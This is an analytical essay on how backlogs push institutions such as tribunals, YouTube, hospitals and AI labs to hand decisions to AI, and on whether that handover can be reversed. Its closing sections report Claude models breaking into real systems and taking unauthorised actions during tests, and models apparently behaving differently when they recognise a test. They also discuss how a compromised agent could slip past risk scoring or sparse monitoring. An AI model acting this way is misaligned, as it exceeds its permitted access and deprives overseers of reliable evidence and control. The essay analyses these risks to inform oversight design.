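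Human review was also only one of several protections. Automated tests can run a program thousands of times and find some faults more reliably than reading the code does. Releasing a change gradually exposes other faults while they affect few people. These methods don't depend on a reviewer staying alert, and a company can often expand them by buying more computing power. If reviewers have been spending three minutes on each change, better tests may protect users more than a promise to read everything.

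This argument depends on the risk score being accurate. In the example, 43% of the harmful changes still get through review, most because nobody opened them. The tests would have to catch those, and tests find only the failures somebody thought to test for. A dishonest employee or a compromised AI agent could also learn which changes score as safe and hide a malicious edit in a routine clean-up. Occasional random reviews of changes scored as low-risk would make that harder.

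Colleagues who review one another's changes catch errors and also learn how the program works, so several people on a team can repair any given part of it. Adams and colleagues studied this effect and consider the trade-off favourable for now, because RADAR handles different work from the typical human review, but they warn that this could change as RADAR takes on more. Most reviewers in Chen and Stratton's data already knew the code, so a company that stops reading its code may have fewer people able to review even its riskiest changes a few years later.

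Smaller companies should also be cautious about copying Meta, which has extensive automated tests, staged releases and enough past incidents to train a risk model. A firm with 50 engineers may have had only a few serious incidents, too few to train a model to recognize dangerous changes. It could still automate review of the simplest changes, such as spelling corrections in documentation, where an error would do little harm and a developer could fix it in minutes.

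## How AI adds to the queues it is meant to clear

A tribunal can't tell the public to stop using chatbots, whereas Meta can slow its own coding agents if reviewers fall too far behind. Adam Hatcher, the judge who heads Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, tested a chatbot by typing that he had just been dismissed and asking what he could do. It prompted him for a few basic facts and made up the rest. According to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026), he found that a person can have an application ready to file within ten minutes and a witness statement a minute later.

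Writing a claim used to take days or require paying a lawyer, which kept many people from filing. If AI removes the need for either, more claims arrive and the backlog grows. The institution may then use AI to decide claims faster, but people can also use AI to contest those decisions.

Rebecca Hilsenrath, chief executive of the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, told MPs that digital tools should make her office 10% more efficient, but that AI also increases demand. The office investigates complaints about government departments and the National Health Service. When a caseworker rejects a complaint, a 20-page challenge may arrive half an hour later, often citing irrelevant law. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026), Hilsenrath forecast that complaints needing investigation would rise by more than 25%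 that year, more than twice the expected efficiency gain. The office had 3,428 complaints waiting for a caseworker in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026), and Hilsenrath expected about 5,500 a year later if the growth continued.

### A small rise in a busy office

The same percentage rise in claims causes much longer delays in an office that is already near capacity. For example, two offices might each be able to finish 100 cases a week, with one receiving 70 and the other 95. If chatbots add 4% to both, then by the queue formula the average time to complete a case rises by about a tenth in the first office. In the second, it more than quadruples, from one working day to just over four.

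AI can also lower capacity, because people file longer documents when they don't have to write them. At a February meeting of the Administrative Court (2026) in the north of England, officials said that AI-written submissions add to the time court lawyers need to prepare cases and judges need to decide them. If each case took 10% longer, the busier office could finish only 91 a week, and its backlog would grow even if it received no more claims than before.

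### UK employment tribunals

Britain's employment tribunals hear disputes between workers and employers. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports about 70,000 open claims by individual workers at the end of June 2026, up 51% from a year earlier, though the count may be about 3% too high. The 2025 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes it gives.

| Single claims | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 |
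|---|---|---|
| Received | about 10,900 | 14,000 |
| Finished | about 6,500 | 6,100 |
| Added to the backlog | about 4,400 | about 7,900 |

The tribunals were already far over capacity in 2025. Even if AI caused all of the rise in claims and the fall in finished cases since then, it would account for less than half of the backlog's growth in the latest quarter. If nobody filed another claim, the tribunals would still need almost three years to clear the backlog at their present pace.

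Judges have linked AI more clearly to the complexity of claims than to their number. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* quotes minutes in which judges call AI "likely behind an increase in the complexity of claims". But EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that Barry Clarke, who heads the tribunals in England and Wales, called this view anecdotal in March 2026 and said the extra claims had no obvious explanation. The government had made no formal assessment either.

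The best evidence that AI increases the number of filings concerns interim relief, an emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker on full pay until the hearing. The Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026) says that Britain used to have perhaps 20 applications a year and most tribunal offices now receive about that many a month, often with signs of AI use. Workers have to apply within seven days of losing their jobs, so a tool that drafts an application in minutes makes an unusually large difference. Most applications fail, and tribunals postpone other hearings to hear them.

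The size of this increase is uncertain. In *Interim relief*, the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper counted published decisions on interim relief and found that they had only roughly trebled since 2023. That count leaves out cases that settled before a decision, so it probably understates the rise.

Other causes could explain much of the general growth in claims. UK unemployment rose during 2025, and more dismissals lead to more claims. However, Clarke noted that the pandemic surge was mainly shorter claims, while the current one includes more complex ones. The Employment Rights Act 2025 should add claims, but many of its new rights had not taken effect by June 2026. The shift to complex cases also started long before chatbots. Discrimination claims now make up 61% of the total, up from around 15% 15 to 20 years ago, according to didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal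 User Group* (2026). The law firm also reports that the tribunals tried to recruit 36 judges and found the equivalent of 25.5, which may help explain why they finish fewer cases.

AI may well be adding to the employment tribunals' backlog, but there is no sign yet that the backlog has led the tribunals to delegate decisions to it. When asked how the tribunals would cope, the justice minister Baroness Levitt listed more judges, legal officers, better case-management systems and remote hearings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment Tribunals Service* (2026). She didn't mention using AI to read or decide claims.

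In Australia, Hatcher is much surer of the cause. The Fair Work Commission used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. That rose to about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, and Hatcher forecast 50,000 to 55,000 for 2025–26. He said "the only reasonable inference" was that growing AI use was the main cause, as the legal scholars Tomlinson and Meers (2026) report in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* But by his account, the disruption from AI became clear in 2025, after the rise of roughly 10,000 cases in 2023–24. Tomlinson and Meers argue that courts need evidence of how AI raises demand before they change their rules in response.

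### How to measure AI's share

AI may also be increasing the number of judicial reviews, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The Administrative Court's *Admin Court User Group Meeting Minutes 24.06.2026* (2026) record about 5,500 new claims in a year, up from just under 4,000. One judge at the meeting suspected that people without lawyers were using AI to help file them.

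Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, propose a way to test whether AI is producing many weak claims. A claimant needs a judge's permission to proceed, and judges refuse it to claims that aren't arguable. If AI is having this effect, judges should be refusing a larger share of claims.

Suppose judges used to refuse 300 of every 1,000 claims, and now refuse 560 of 1,400. Refusals have risen by 260 and permissions by 140, so about two thirds of the growth is in weak claims. If judges still refused 30%, the extra claims would be about as good as the old ones, but AI could still have caused the increase, because chatbots can help people bring good claims too. The refusal rate is therefore a better measure of the extra claims' quality than of AI's share of them.

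Comparing claims filed with and without lawyers would help show whether AI is adding to the queue, since AI should increase claims more among people without lawyers. The Fair Work Commission is adding a question about AI use to its forms. The answers will show how many people used AI, but some of them would have filed anyway.

Another method is to break the growth in appeals into its parts, as the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* does. Appeals over support for children with special educational needs rose from 4,277 in 2016–17 to 29,446 in 2025–26. About 60% of the increase came from more families requesting support and 40% from a greater tendency to appeal. Chatbots would most obviously affect the tendency to appeal, though they can also help parents write the initial request. Much of the growth came before chatbots were common.

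Six UK ombudsmen, the last stage for complaints about public services, handled 16% to 42% more complaints in 2024–25 than two years earlier. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's briefing *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) gives investigation outcomes for four schemes, where investigators found fault in 71% to 86% of cases. This suggests that the growth isn't mostly unfounded complaints, but the figures leave out complaints turned away before investigation. The briefing names AI as one of three likely causes of the growth, alongside strained public services and greater public awareness, but describes the evidence as thin.

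Success rates can also be out of date. In April–June 2026, claimants filed 55% more benefits appeals than a year earlier and won 60% of the cases that went to a hearing, the same share as before. But the average case took 37 weeks to finish, so most of those hearings concerned appeals from before the surge. The success rate in early 2027 will be much better evidence of whether the extra appeals are as strong as earlier ones.

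### False citations and security reports

A chatbot can invent a court ruling in seconds, and a judge or opposing lawyer then has to search for it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had counted 712 decisions worldwide that dealt with AI-invented material, about 90% of them from that year. One New York judge complained of having to research lawyers' misuse of AI instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that his count of suspected and confirmed UK cases reached 100 in October 2026.

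These numbers are tiny compared with the millions of cases that courts handle. The larger burden may be checking honest filings. If a document cites 20 cases and each takes three minutes to look up, verifying them takes an hour even when all 20 are real. Software can safely do part of this work by checking whether each ruling exists, which has a definite answer, but it is much harder to check whether a ruling supports the lawyer's argument.

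Open-source software projects have faced a similar problem with reports of security flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who found such flaws. In 2025, fewer than 5% of reports described a real flaw, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, blamed a flood of AI-written reports and ended the payments in January 2026.

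By that spring, Stenberg said that the junk had almost disappeared and that people were sending many good reports, nearly all written with AI's help. Ending the payments may have discouraged people who were only after money. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system's core, described a similar improvement in that project, which pays no rewards of its own. Better AI models are therefore a more likely explanation for most of the change.

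Better reports didn't shorten the queue. A developer can close a false report after checking it, but a real one also needs a fix, tests and a public warning. Ignoring reports also became more dangerous, because more of the waiting reports described flaws an attacker could use.

### Limiting what comes in

Institutions can respond to a surge in filings without delegating decisions to AI. The guidance on interim relief allows judges to set page and word limits, and normally gives each application three hours, including one for reading. If the documents would take longer than that hour to read, the judge asks each side to pick the most important ones. The Fair Work Commission has redesigned a claim form so that workers must say what their employer did wrong, according to HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent*. It has also added an online eligibility questionnaire and shortened most settlement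 meetings to about an hour.

Length limits keep few people out, since a chatbot can shorten a document as easily as it can pad one. Fees keep out more people, including some with good claims. In 2013 the UK government began charging up to £1,200 to take a claim through an employment tribunal, and single claims fell by about two thirds. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, which suggests that the fees did not mainly deter weak ones. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented access to justice.

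An extra stage before appeal can also lead people with good cases to give up. Someone refused personal independence payment, a UK disability benefit, has to ask the benefits department to reconsider before going to a tribunal. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that without this stage the tribunal might receive at least three times as many appeals. Its figures imply that about 112,000 people gave up after an unsuccessful reconsideration in 2025–26. Of those who appealed, 65% won. The people who gave up may have had weaker cases, but if one in five would have won, more than 22,000 people missed out on a better award.

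Some of the claims that AI adds are ones people should always have been able to bring. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to win a case against the energy company SSE over a defunct meter. Even Hatcher, who warns that chatbots give false hope to people with weak cases, told iTnews that it is "a win in terms of access to justice" when a chatbot tells a dismissed worker how to apply and that the deadline is 21 days. Before chatbots, a queue could be short because few people had been wronged or because many couldn't afford to complain.

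The institution can also add capacity, without keeping anyone out. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that about 13% more capacity would have prevented the rise in the benefits tribunal's backlog since 2021–22. Special educational needs appeals would have needed about 21% more, and immigration and asylum appeals 35%. Those increases might not have been feasible because judges are hard to recruit, but 13% is small compared with the two thirds of claimants whom the fees deterred.

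## What happens once the backlog is gone

The backlog of unemployment appeals that Nevada used to justify its AI tool had already eased by the time the tool was nearly ready to launch. The Nevada Independent reports that the state had by then spent about $1.1 million of the tool's $2.6 million price, and it went ahead with the project. That may have been reasonable, because the tool could still save hours on long rulings, and referees with fewer people waiting have more time to check each draft. But State Senator Skip Daly, a critic of the project, warned that "you get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

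In the toy model, reviewers go back to checking carefully without being told to, because time spent on each case delays fewer people when the queue is short. In practice, this happens only if the institution still has enough reviewers and lets them spend the time on checking.

### What makes delegation stick

Suppose an office receives 400 cases a week and each takes an hour by hand, so it needs 400 hours of staff time a week. With an AI tool and a proper check, each case takes 25 minutes, and the office needs only about 167 hours. If it doesn't replace people who leave, its staff time might fall to 200 hours a week without a backlog forming. If it then switched off the tool, it could finish only 200 cases a week, and a backlog would grow by 200 cases a week until it had hired and trained more people.

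Targets can have the same effect even if nobody leaves. A manager who saw referees finish 20 rulings a week during the rush may make 20 the normal target, and then the referees never get back the time for checking. Time limits can be slow to change. The US Patent Office kept nearly the same schedule of examiners' hours for four decades after 1976.

Money already spent on a tool also creates pressure to keep it, because an official who cancels a project has to explain what the money bought. Nevada still dropped its AI invoicing project after spending $1.1 million that it could not recover either way. Returning to manual work is probably harder once a budget counts on the tool's savings, because the agency then has to ask for new money to pay for that work.

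### YouTube without its moderators

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent moderators home because of the pandemic and relied more on software, and both warned of more mistakes, according to Connecticut Public's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators* (2020). YouTube had about 10,000 people filtering content, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). The period that followed is a useful natural experiment because YouTube lost reviewers for a reason unrelated to the quality of its software.

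YouTube's software already found most of the videos that broke its rules, but people normally decided whether to remove them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that every quarter, reviewers decided that millions of these flagged videos could stay up. With fewer reviewers, the company could either remove only the videos they had time to check, which would leave more harmful ones online, or let the software remove videos unchecked, which would take down more harmless ones. It chose the second option. Where it suspected violent extremism or danger to children, it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

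The removal counts in the table come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), the appeal counts from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the figures for a later quarter from Google's *Transparency Report*. The percentages in the last row are calculated from these.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | A later quarter, published by March 2025 |
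|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 | 482,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Between the first two quarters, appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by about 120,000. If the earlier pattern would otherwise have continued, about three quarters of the extra appeals succeeded. Removals rose 87% between the two quarters, but they were only 27% higher than in the same months of 2019, when YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020).

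Nobody knows how many removals were wrong in total, because owners didn't appeal 97% of them. YouTube stopped giving strikes for most removals that no person had reviewed. Because three strikes in 90 days can close a channel, withholding strikes limited the harm from mistakes, but it also gave owners less reason to appeal.

#### How much human review came back

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. Software was still the first to detect most removed videos, with 95% in spring 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and 96.5% in the later quarter, according to Google. These figures don't show how many videos a person checked before removal. By the later quarter, reinstatements had fallen back to nearly their old share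 of removals, though better software may have contributed as much as the returning reviewers did.

Much of the automation stayed across the industry. In April 2020 EFF asked platforms to promise to restore human review, because measures adopted in a crisis often outlast it. In 2026 EFF concluded that automated moderation had become permanent. A former member of Meta's Adult Nudity team, which received over a million pieces of content a day, offers an explanation in *Who watches the automated watchmen*, a post on the blog of the moderation vendor Checkstep. The former employee argues that no team would volunteer to undo automation after watching it clear a massive backlog.

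YouTube's recent changes rely partly on its users. During a crackdown on low-quality AI videos, YouTube closed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views and began testing surveys that ask viewers to help identify such videos (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). People who make videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown hurt them too. In October 2026, YouTube was also testing a way for channels to edit or delete videos that may break its spam rules (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*). This may save some channels from a penalty, but it also leaves part of the checking to their owners.

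Several things made the 2020 reversal easier. The owner of a removed video can see that it is gone, whereas an asylum claimant may never learn that a summary left something out. YouTube had a simple appeal process and assigned extra staff to it, so evidence of mistakes arrived within one quarter. Reviewers were at home and could return to work. Putting a video back also takes almost no work, although the creator can't recover the lost views.

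### Do people lose the skill?

A hospital that switches off its AI may still have all its doctors, but they may have become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

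In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The data are compatible with a drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

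The centres' workload also changed around the time AI arrived. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but there is no record of how long they spent looking. Patients from the waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas, though the drop in detection remained after adjusting for age and sex. Some of that drop may therefore have come from working through the backlog rather than from AI's effect on doctors.

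The results with the software switched on add to this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because using AI had made doctors worse at examinations without it. A change in patients or workload would also explain why both rates were low. The number of advanced adenomas, the most important kind, found per examination hardly changed.

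A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. These data make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from where they started. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

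Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore be a habit of waiting for the software, which fades once doctors stop using it. If so, a hospital could return to unaided work fairly safely, but might have trouble on a day when the system crashes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, which Budzyń and colleagues themselves call hypothesis-generating. A three-year Japanese study found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, though the doctors may also have improved with practice over that time. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply be moving their attention to other parts of the job,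 a shift that becomes unsafe if hospitals don't maintain doctors' unaided skills.

For now, lost skill looks like a weaker obstacle to reversal than lost staff. But these studies cover doctors who find growths on a screen, most of whom learned to do so before AI arrived. A benefits referee who has only ever edited AI drafts might find it much harder to write a ruling from scratch.

### Clearing a backlog with more people

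The UK's Home Office says it has cleared its backlog of modern slavery cases, and it doesn't credit AI. These cases go through the National Referral Mechanism, a system set up in 2009 to identify and support victims (Migration Observatory, *Migrants and modern slavery protection in the UK*, 2025). In October 2024 the government promised to eliminate the backlog within two years by hiring 200 more staff (Jacques, *Government promises to eliminate backlog of modern slavery case within two years*, 2024). Scottish Legal News reported that 23,300 cases were waiting.

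The Home Office's *Modern slavery decision backlog cleared* (October 2026) reports that 6,277 cases were awaiting a final decision at the end of September, 80% below the 2023 peak of 31,101. "Cleared" doesn't have to mean zero, since an office always has some cases in progress, but the announcement doesn't define the term. Nearly a third of the fall came before the 2024 promise, so the new staff can't have caused all of it.

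The announcement also doesn't give the cost. If each of the 200 recruits cost £50,000 a year for two years, the total would be £20 million. Dividing that by the fall in the queue after the promise gives about £1,200 per case. This is only a rough guess. The cost per decision would be lower, because the recruits also had to help decide new cases.

The Home Office also doesn't say whether it checked the quality of the faster decisions. In After Exploitation and ATMG's *Modern Slavery Reconsiderations* (2025), the solicitor Silvia Nicolaou Garcia reports seeing more decisions "made with less evidence". Organisations that support victims also described people the Home Office refused because they couldn't say how many clients they had seen in a day. These accounts come from advocates, date from partway through the two years, and don't show how common such refusals were. Auditing a sample of decisions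 from 2023 and 2026 would be much more informative.

Checking makes sense because the Home Office had sped up asylum decisions a year before the promise, and the quality of its sampled decisions fell. IPPR's *The asylum backlog* reports about 50,000 first decisions in the last three months of 2023, five times as many as a year earlier. Staff decided some obviously strong claims without a full interview, which was probably a sensible way to save time. Even so, 98,599 cases were waiting that December. Hiring people avoids dependence on a tool, but people in a hurry can skip the same steps.

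### Why some delegation ends

An institution can return to human decisions only if its staff can keep up with new cases without the tool. YouTube's shortage of reviewers was temporary, so it could give some of the work back to them. Meta could hardly have hired enough people to review a million items a day for nudity, so it would probably have kept the automation even with a high error rate. In such cases, it makes more sense to ask how well the company checks its software than when it will stop using it.

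Having enough staff doesn't guarantee that an institution will reverse the delegation. Australia kept Robodebt going for almost three years after its errors surfaced, while its tribunal losses stayed unpublished and the government relied on the money in its budget. YouTube published its appeal results within months, and it had a financial reason to care about wrongly removed videos because it earns money from the ones people watch. The comparison is rough, since a video platform and a welfare agency differ in many other ways, but it suggests that delegation is easier to reverse when mistakes become public quickly and hurt the institution.

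Nevada could probably still go back to having referees write rulings themselves, since they know how and the queue is short. That will become harder if the state leaves referees' posts empty because the tool makes them look unnecessary. The next recession would then bring far more appeals than the remaining referees could decide by hand, or even check carefully.

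## What the pattern suggests for more capable AI

AI companies have handed more of their own work to AI than Nevada's referees have, and they face the same shortage of people to check it. Their backlog is the code, experiments and activity records that AI systems produce and a person is supposed to judge. Anthropic, for example, reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

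An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need 45 hours a day to read the same share at the same speed. Some of the new code is probably throwaway scripts that nobody would have reviewed in 2024 either. Even so, people can't be giving each line nearly as much attention as they used to.

### Who checks the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes human code review as "a new bottleneck". An automated Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can join the main program. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site. The checks in use at the time had missed these bugs, so the reviewer adds protection, but it would still have missed about two thirds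 of them.

Anthropic advises other software teams to work in a similar way, with AI reviewing every change and ranking its findings by severity. Engineers judge whether the change does what the team intended and whether the risk is acceptable. An engineer who relies on a list of findings to judge risk can't see what the list leaves out, and an asylum caseworker who relies on a summary has much the same problem.

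Anthropic has delegated research too. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude studied how staff had done each task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it was automated. The grader may overstate automation, but a constant bias couldn't easily produce such a steep rise.

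The same report gives figures for how Anthropic monitors the AI agents working on its systems:

| Stage | Volume |
|---|---|
| Agent decisions analysed, August 2026 | more than 1 billion |
| Actions blocked in advance | about 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged afterwards | about 100,000 a week |
| Flagged transcripts passed to a person | about 50 a week |

People therefore see one flagged transcript in 2,000. If each took ten minutes to read, reading them all would require more than 400 full-time reviewers, while one person could read 50 in about a day. Most flags are probably harmless, so sending people only the worst makes sense if the ranking is good. But if 200 of the 100,000 contained a serious problem, even a perfect ranking would show people only a quarter of them. The ranking determines what Anthropic's staff learn about their own agents, so it matters much more than an email filter's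 sorting.

#### Outside evaluators have the same problem

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model completes on half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. To time a 27-hour task, METR needs a skilled person to spend more than three working days on it. At that rate of doubling, the length grows about tenfold in a year, so evaluators need ever longer tasks and have less time to prepare them.

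AI improves more slowly on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Institutions may therefore be able to produce much more work with AI before they can rely on it to judge that work well.

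METR has also examined Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic didn't adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic gave a critic access and allowed it to publish that finding, which is more than Cigna or Robodebt's managers did.

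### What AI companies share with a benefits office

AI companies and benefits offices both have too few reviewers and lose a lot by waiting. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that as agents become able to do the work of a team, what is lost by not using them grows until it favors adoption. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Better safeguards may justify the change, since Anthropic believes they have made a failure less likely, but a single failure could now do more damage.

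An AI company also has rivals, whereas no competing agency will take over Nevada's appeals if the state slows down. In the toy model, a rival close behind raises the value of a reviewer's minute just as a long queue does, because the rival may catch up during the review. Competition could therefore lead to hurried review even without a backlog, so the backlog is only part of the cause at AI companies. They chose to produce the extra work, largely to move faster, and the queue for review came afterwards.

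The comparison with ordinary case work becomes less reliable as AI gets more capable, for four reasons. Each affects the test for premature delegation, which is whether an institution knows the error rate, can catch errors, can undo them and can stop the system.

### When the AI is better than its reviewers

A reviewer can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If p is the AI's error rate, m is the share of errors the reviewer misses and f is the share of right answers the reviewer spoils, then:

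remaining error rate = pm + (1 − p)f

Suppose a reviewer misses half of the errors and changes 1% of the right answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, review leaves about 59 wrong. If the AI gets only 10 wrong, review leaves about 15 wrong, so people would be better off without review. Requiring human sign-off could then cause harm even if the reviewer is attentive.

An AI's error rate also becomes harder to measure as the AI improves. Suppose staff make the right yes-or-no decision 95% of the time, an AI does so 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 5.9% of cases, and the AI would be right in 84% of those. An office that treated its staff's answers as correct would overestimate the AI's error rate almost sixfold and might reject a tool that would help people. It would need a more reliable check, such as the later cancer diagnoses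 that showed which tumours the Swedish radiologists had missed.

It isn't always obvious whether a person or a model would make the better decision. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how the session ended preferred the best model's suggestion over the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A company would gain from letting the model decide in the first kind of case and lose in the second, but it has to tell them apart before it knows the outcome.

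Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open research question, whether a weak supervisor can reliably train a stronger AI. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could check their progress against a number, which supervisors of more capable AI usually don't have.

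### One fault in many institutions

If fifty benefits agencies use the same model, they may all wrongly refuse the same kind of person. Some people could then fare much worse even if the total number of errors falls. Suppose three insurers each wrongly reject 5% of applicants. All three will wrongly reject the same applicant in one case in 8,000 if their mistakes are unrelated, but in one case in 20 if they share a model and its mistakes.

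Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno connect this to earlier work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even though it makes each user's decisions more accurate. They don't consider the outcome inevitable. Institutions might choose different models, give the same model different information or have people challenge its advice. One advantage of a shared fault is that a developer who finds it can fix it for everyone.

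A shared model also makes errors harder to catch, because if the claims office and the appeals office both use it, an appeal may fail for the same reason as the original claim. It is also harder to switch off. One agency that stops using its model can borrow staff from elsewhere, but if fifty stop in the same week, they all have backlogs and nobody has staff to lend. Agencies that share a model would need to plan for that together, and the vendor's total number of customers matters to each of them.

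### Errors that aren't random

A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, may make its errors mostly in the cases where they do the most damage. Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases. One makes random mistakes that cost $1,000 each, an average of 10 cents per case. The other fails only when it has access to a payment system, and its failures cost $10 million each, an average of $1,000 per case. An accuracy threshold would treat the two systems alike because their error rates are the same.

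Tests have produced some evidence of such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after a misconfigured test gave them internet access. In a fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

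The institute later replayed its scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often recognised that an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, a low error rate in testing is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

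An office that suspects this can't establish the error rate just by running more finished cases through the system. It also needs tests that look like real work and checks that don't rely on the system's own account of what it did. People can catch the system's errors only if it can't predict which cases they will read. The person with authority to stop the system must be able to do so without its cooperation, for example by withdrawing its access to the payment system.

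### Decisions nobody can undo

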